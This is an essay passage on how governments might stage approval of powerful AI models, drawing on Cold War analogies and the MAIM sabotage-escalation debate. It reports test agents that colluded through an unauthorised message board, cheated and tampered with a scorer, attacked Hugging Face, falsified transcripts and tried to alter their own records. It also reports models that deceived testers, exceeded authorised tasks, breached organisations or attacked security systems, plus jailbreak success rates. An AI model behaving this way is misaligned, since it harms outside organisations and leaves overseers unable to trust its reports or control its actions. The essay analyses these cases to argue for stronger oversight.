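A government that trained its own model could copy OpenAI's arrangements, since it would control the computers, the staff and the release. It would also copy their main weakness, a conflict of interest. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its own product can go on sale, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The CIA's director had a similar conflict when he chose which projects the Special Group would see.

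OpenAI's release review has nevertheless been more than a formality. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in testing the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved it even though, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved in other ways and gave up less often on hard tasks.

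That example applies only partly to governments. A company has a commercial reason to reject a model that misleads its customers, who would soon complain if the company accepted it. Nobody outside a secret government programme would know enough to complain, so the programme would need a reviewer whose career did not depend on its success.

### When a government gives the order

Governments have had more trouble making staged decisions about models they do not own. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models on 2 June. The Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos 5 and its public derivative, Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

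The restriction was a Commerce Department export control that barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign person without a licence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. He argues that the government has no standard process for judging the security risks of such models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. His criticism is persuasive because the order made two whole products unavailable for 18 days, whereas OpenAI later withheld one set of Astra's abilities and sold the rest.

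The administration also tried a narrower approach. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers. This is a kind of staged approval, but the June order expressly did not create compulsory licensing, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that refused to comply.

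### Testing as a source of harm

A trained model consists of weights, which are stored numbers that anyone with access can copy. Weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so on a disconnected disk they are more inert than the A-12, whose crews had to keep flying dangerous training missions, or the Bay of Pigs brigade, which grew restive in its camps. This is the best argument that a government could safely hold a dangerous model in reserve. However, officials have to run the model to find out what it can do.

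OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly separate environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI used internally, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time.

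The inquiry found that the reason agents gave most often for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. An official reviewing the test in advance might have worried about a model that hated its restrictions or served a foreign power, but would have been less likely to imagine hundreds of agents attacking a company to get a better mark.

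On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These cases vary in seriousness, but there are enough of them that it is hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as an isolated accident.

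One could reply that containment failed in these cases and that engineers can improve it. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. It also built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

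The result for Astra is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, which the company modelled on an incident it already understood. Good behaviour in one version does not guarantee it in the next, as GPT-6.1 showed. And if the public safeguards would have stopped the attack, OpenAI had been protecting outsiders less well during internal tests than during ordinary commercial use. Staged approval usually assumes that danger rises with each step, so officials examine the last one most closely. For AI, they should treat a test of dangerous abilities as an operation needing its own approval, with a written limit on which networks the model can reach and a named person who can shut it down.

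### Undoing a release

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can undo much of a release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use, and it returned on 30 June. Governments never had that power over weapons they had sold or hacking tools that had leaked. Withdrawing a model stops further use but does not repair any harm users have already done with it.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it for as long as they have suitable computers, and the owner may never learn how many copies exist. Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with them about much else, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) also calls security at most AI developers remarkably lax. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation and network controls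 around its training. The published reason was to contain the company's own agents, but the controls may also hinder spies.

Even without a theft, a capability held in reserve loses value as other developers catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download, at about four months. If the gap for a dangerous ability is similar, a government that withholds a model has roughly that long before a comparable one is publicly available. A 90-day review, the normal limit under the American policy on pathogen research, would take up three-quarters of that time.

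The four-month figure measures general performance, so the gap could be wider for hacking or biology. A developer of open models could also decide not to publish a particularly dangerous one. Even so, such a short lead makes withholding a model a poor way to keep an ability out of the world for years, but a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, which is what OpenAI says it wants from Daybreak. The delay is useful if testers repair hospitals' and power companies' software before others catch up. A decision to withhold a model should therefore expire after a short period, and the six months Britain uses for its authorisations would be longer than the average lead.

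### Locks on nuclear weapons

A government can keep a capability ready without letting the people near it use it on their own, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the United States to fitting coded locks on the nuclear weapons it had sent, or would send, to NATO commands in Europe. Allied forces were to use some of these weapons in a war, and American officials feared that a foreign unit, a thief or a lone soldier might set one off first. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authorities.

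With such a lock, a crew can guard, maintain and position a weapon without being able to detonate it. The CIA's assassination capability had no equivalent, because Harvey both looked after it and could use it. But the Navy's submarine missiles had no such locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

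Astra's safeguards similarly limit what customers can do with the model. OpenAI has trained it to refuse certain requests, added software that screens for cyber abuse, and set up monitors to interrupt suspicious tasks. But a nuclear lock only has to check a code, whereas these safeguards have to assess what a user intends. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask the model to find flaws in the same program. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past Astra's own refusals. Other safeguards might have stopped those requests, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a nuclear lock.

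A stolen warhead also keeps its lock, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights comes without the screening software on the company's servers. A thief with enough skill can also retrain the model to refuse less. A government could encrypt the weights of a model held in reserve and require two officials in different departments to supply the keys. This would be an improvement on trusting the people who run the project, but it would protect only the stored file, not a copy that someone took while the model was running.

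### What an approving official can see

An official can learn more about an AI model before approving it than Kennedy could about the Bay of Pigs invasion. A developer can repeat a test under slightly different conditions as many times as it can pay for the computing, whereas the brigade could land only once. Tests like these revealed GPT-6.1's behaviour before any customer used it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a fuller record than Bissell gave the Church Committee, in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

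The records are useful only if they are accurate. More than 7% of those transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. Greenblatt says that the examples were easy to notice and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so the transcripts remained usable. But the agents had also tried to alter records of their own actions, though they did not succeed in the transcripts that the investigators saw. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. An official who reads only the model's own account is therefore trusting the applicant, and should insist on records that the model cannot change.

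Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built another version from 20 more recent flaws. Each new generation of models may need new tests before anyone can interpret the results, and the people best able to write those tests often work for the developer.

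Outsiders see less than the company does. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of METR's account, three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their agreement with the company excluded how well its safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether its planned repairs were adequate. An official deciding whether to let training continue would need to know all three.

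The American government probably could not yet answer them for itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing, puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at $15 million. Just Security points out that the June order ruled out compulsory licensing but called for a government benchmark that could show when a model had crossed a dangerous cybersecurity threshold. Officials would then have a test that was not written by an applicant.

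The framework for these reviews was ready in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic uncertainties such as which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen, and calls for Congress to legislate.

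Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that reason does not apply to the identity of the deciding official, the threshold for refusal or the time limit. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the volatility of the administration's decisions. Secret rules make it difficult to tell whether a decision changed because of new evidence or because officials simply changed their minds.

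A second scheme leaves most of the checking to the companies. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. It calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that company representatives had met officials to discuss the next steps. The companies agreed to have their teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and the oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors could be valuable if they can publish unwelcome findings, but until then the government has to rely largely on what the companies tell it.

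### Hours for some decisions, months for others

A release can usually wait. OpenAI lost some weeks of training and missed an October launch, and neither delay is known to have caused a disaster. A month-long review would still be quick compared with that of the A-12, which the 303 Committee spent more than a year refusing to deploy.

Agents that are already running leave much less time for a decision. At Hugging Face, hundreds of them were exploiting one agent's discovery within hours. The Special Group met once a week at its most active, and even an official reachable by telephone could not have considered each agent's actions. OpenAI has responded by letting monitoring software stop a task automatically. In some of its products the user then reviews the action before the model continues, and in others the task ends. This reverses the arrangement at the Bay of Pigs, where the landing went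 ahead unless Kennedy stopped it. Officials can use the same rule for systems that act too fast for them, by approving the limits in advance and requiring their own approval for any restart.

Rivalry between states can leave less time for review than the technology itself would allow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a difference of several months in AI capabilities could give one state a massive strategic advantage. A leader who believes this will think every review helps the enemy. But the argument depends on a short lead being decisive, and there is little evidence for that so far, because rivals have kept catching up. The argument would become much stronger if AI systems began to do AI research without people, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

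### A ladder for sabotaging a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) respond to the fear of such a lead by proposing a very different kind of staging, in which one government attacks another's AI project step by step. They expect that if one state seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks, other states will sabotage its project rather than accept domination. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

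| Rung | What the attacker does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building and where | The rival mistakes spying for preparation to attack |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with training so that the model turns out badly | The rival blames an ordinary fault, or the wrong country |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre or its power supply | Retaliation, and harm to others who use the same power |
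| Physical attack | Destroys data centres | Deaths, and a probable war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unconnected with AI | A war between nuclear powers |

The ladder of sabotage options also includes stealing the rival's model weights, which would narrow its lead without stopping its work. The rival could not undo the theft.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to clarify the escalation ladder in advance so that a rival knows what will follow if it continues. The argument has some force, because if states are going to interfere with one another's projects anyway, they had better start with limited measures than with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could tie the threats to a specific activity, such as a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human researchers. They hope that fear of sabotage would eventually persuade rivals to accept inspections.

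Clearly defined stages do not ensure that escalation is gradual. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that AI-enabled operations below the level of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war without any intermediate steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the less drastic options might disappear. If AI systems become very good at finding and fixing security flaws, large projects may resist covert sabotage and cyberattack. A leader deciding whether to act would then have only the threat of a missile left, with no option short of war.

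Attribution is another difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI could imitate another country's code and methods, so the victim might not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because its purpose is to stop a project, not to retaliate, and sabotage stops it whoever is responsible. That is right about the immediate damage, but they also say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival will miss the warning if it thinks the failure was a software bug, and will draw the wrong lesson if it blames a third country. Iranian engineers blamed bad parts for Stuxnet's effects for years, so the attack gave Iran no warning in that time.

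Governments could also misjudge a rival's AI work and attack for the wrong reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that either side could observe the other reliably. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that warns of AI catastrophe, finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. If a developer doesn't know what its model can do until it has tested it, a foreign intelligence service will usually know even less.

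The most important disagreement for staged approval is over timing. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections give months to years. A government with months to respond could check its intelligence, send a warning and try a limited step. If it expects only days, it has a reason to attack on weak evidence before the research begins, or to delegate the decision to someone who can act at once.

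A mistaken attack could be disastrous. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel could help a government explain that an apparent attack came from a runaway agent, but a government that had ordered covert sabotage would be tempted to give the same explanation.

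The ladder leaves out how officials inside the attacking government would approve each rung. As in other cyber operations, the attacker would need access well in advance, so the most important approval might come long before any crisis. In the United States, the defence secretary may be able to approve some of that work under powers the president has delegated, but a physical attack would surely need the president's own approval. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) found in July that no American office was responsible for extending deterrence policy to threats such as the theft of model weights. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its announced purpose is to keep the United States in the lead, which leaves open who would decide how to respond to a theft or whether to sabotage a rival.
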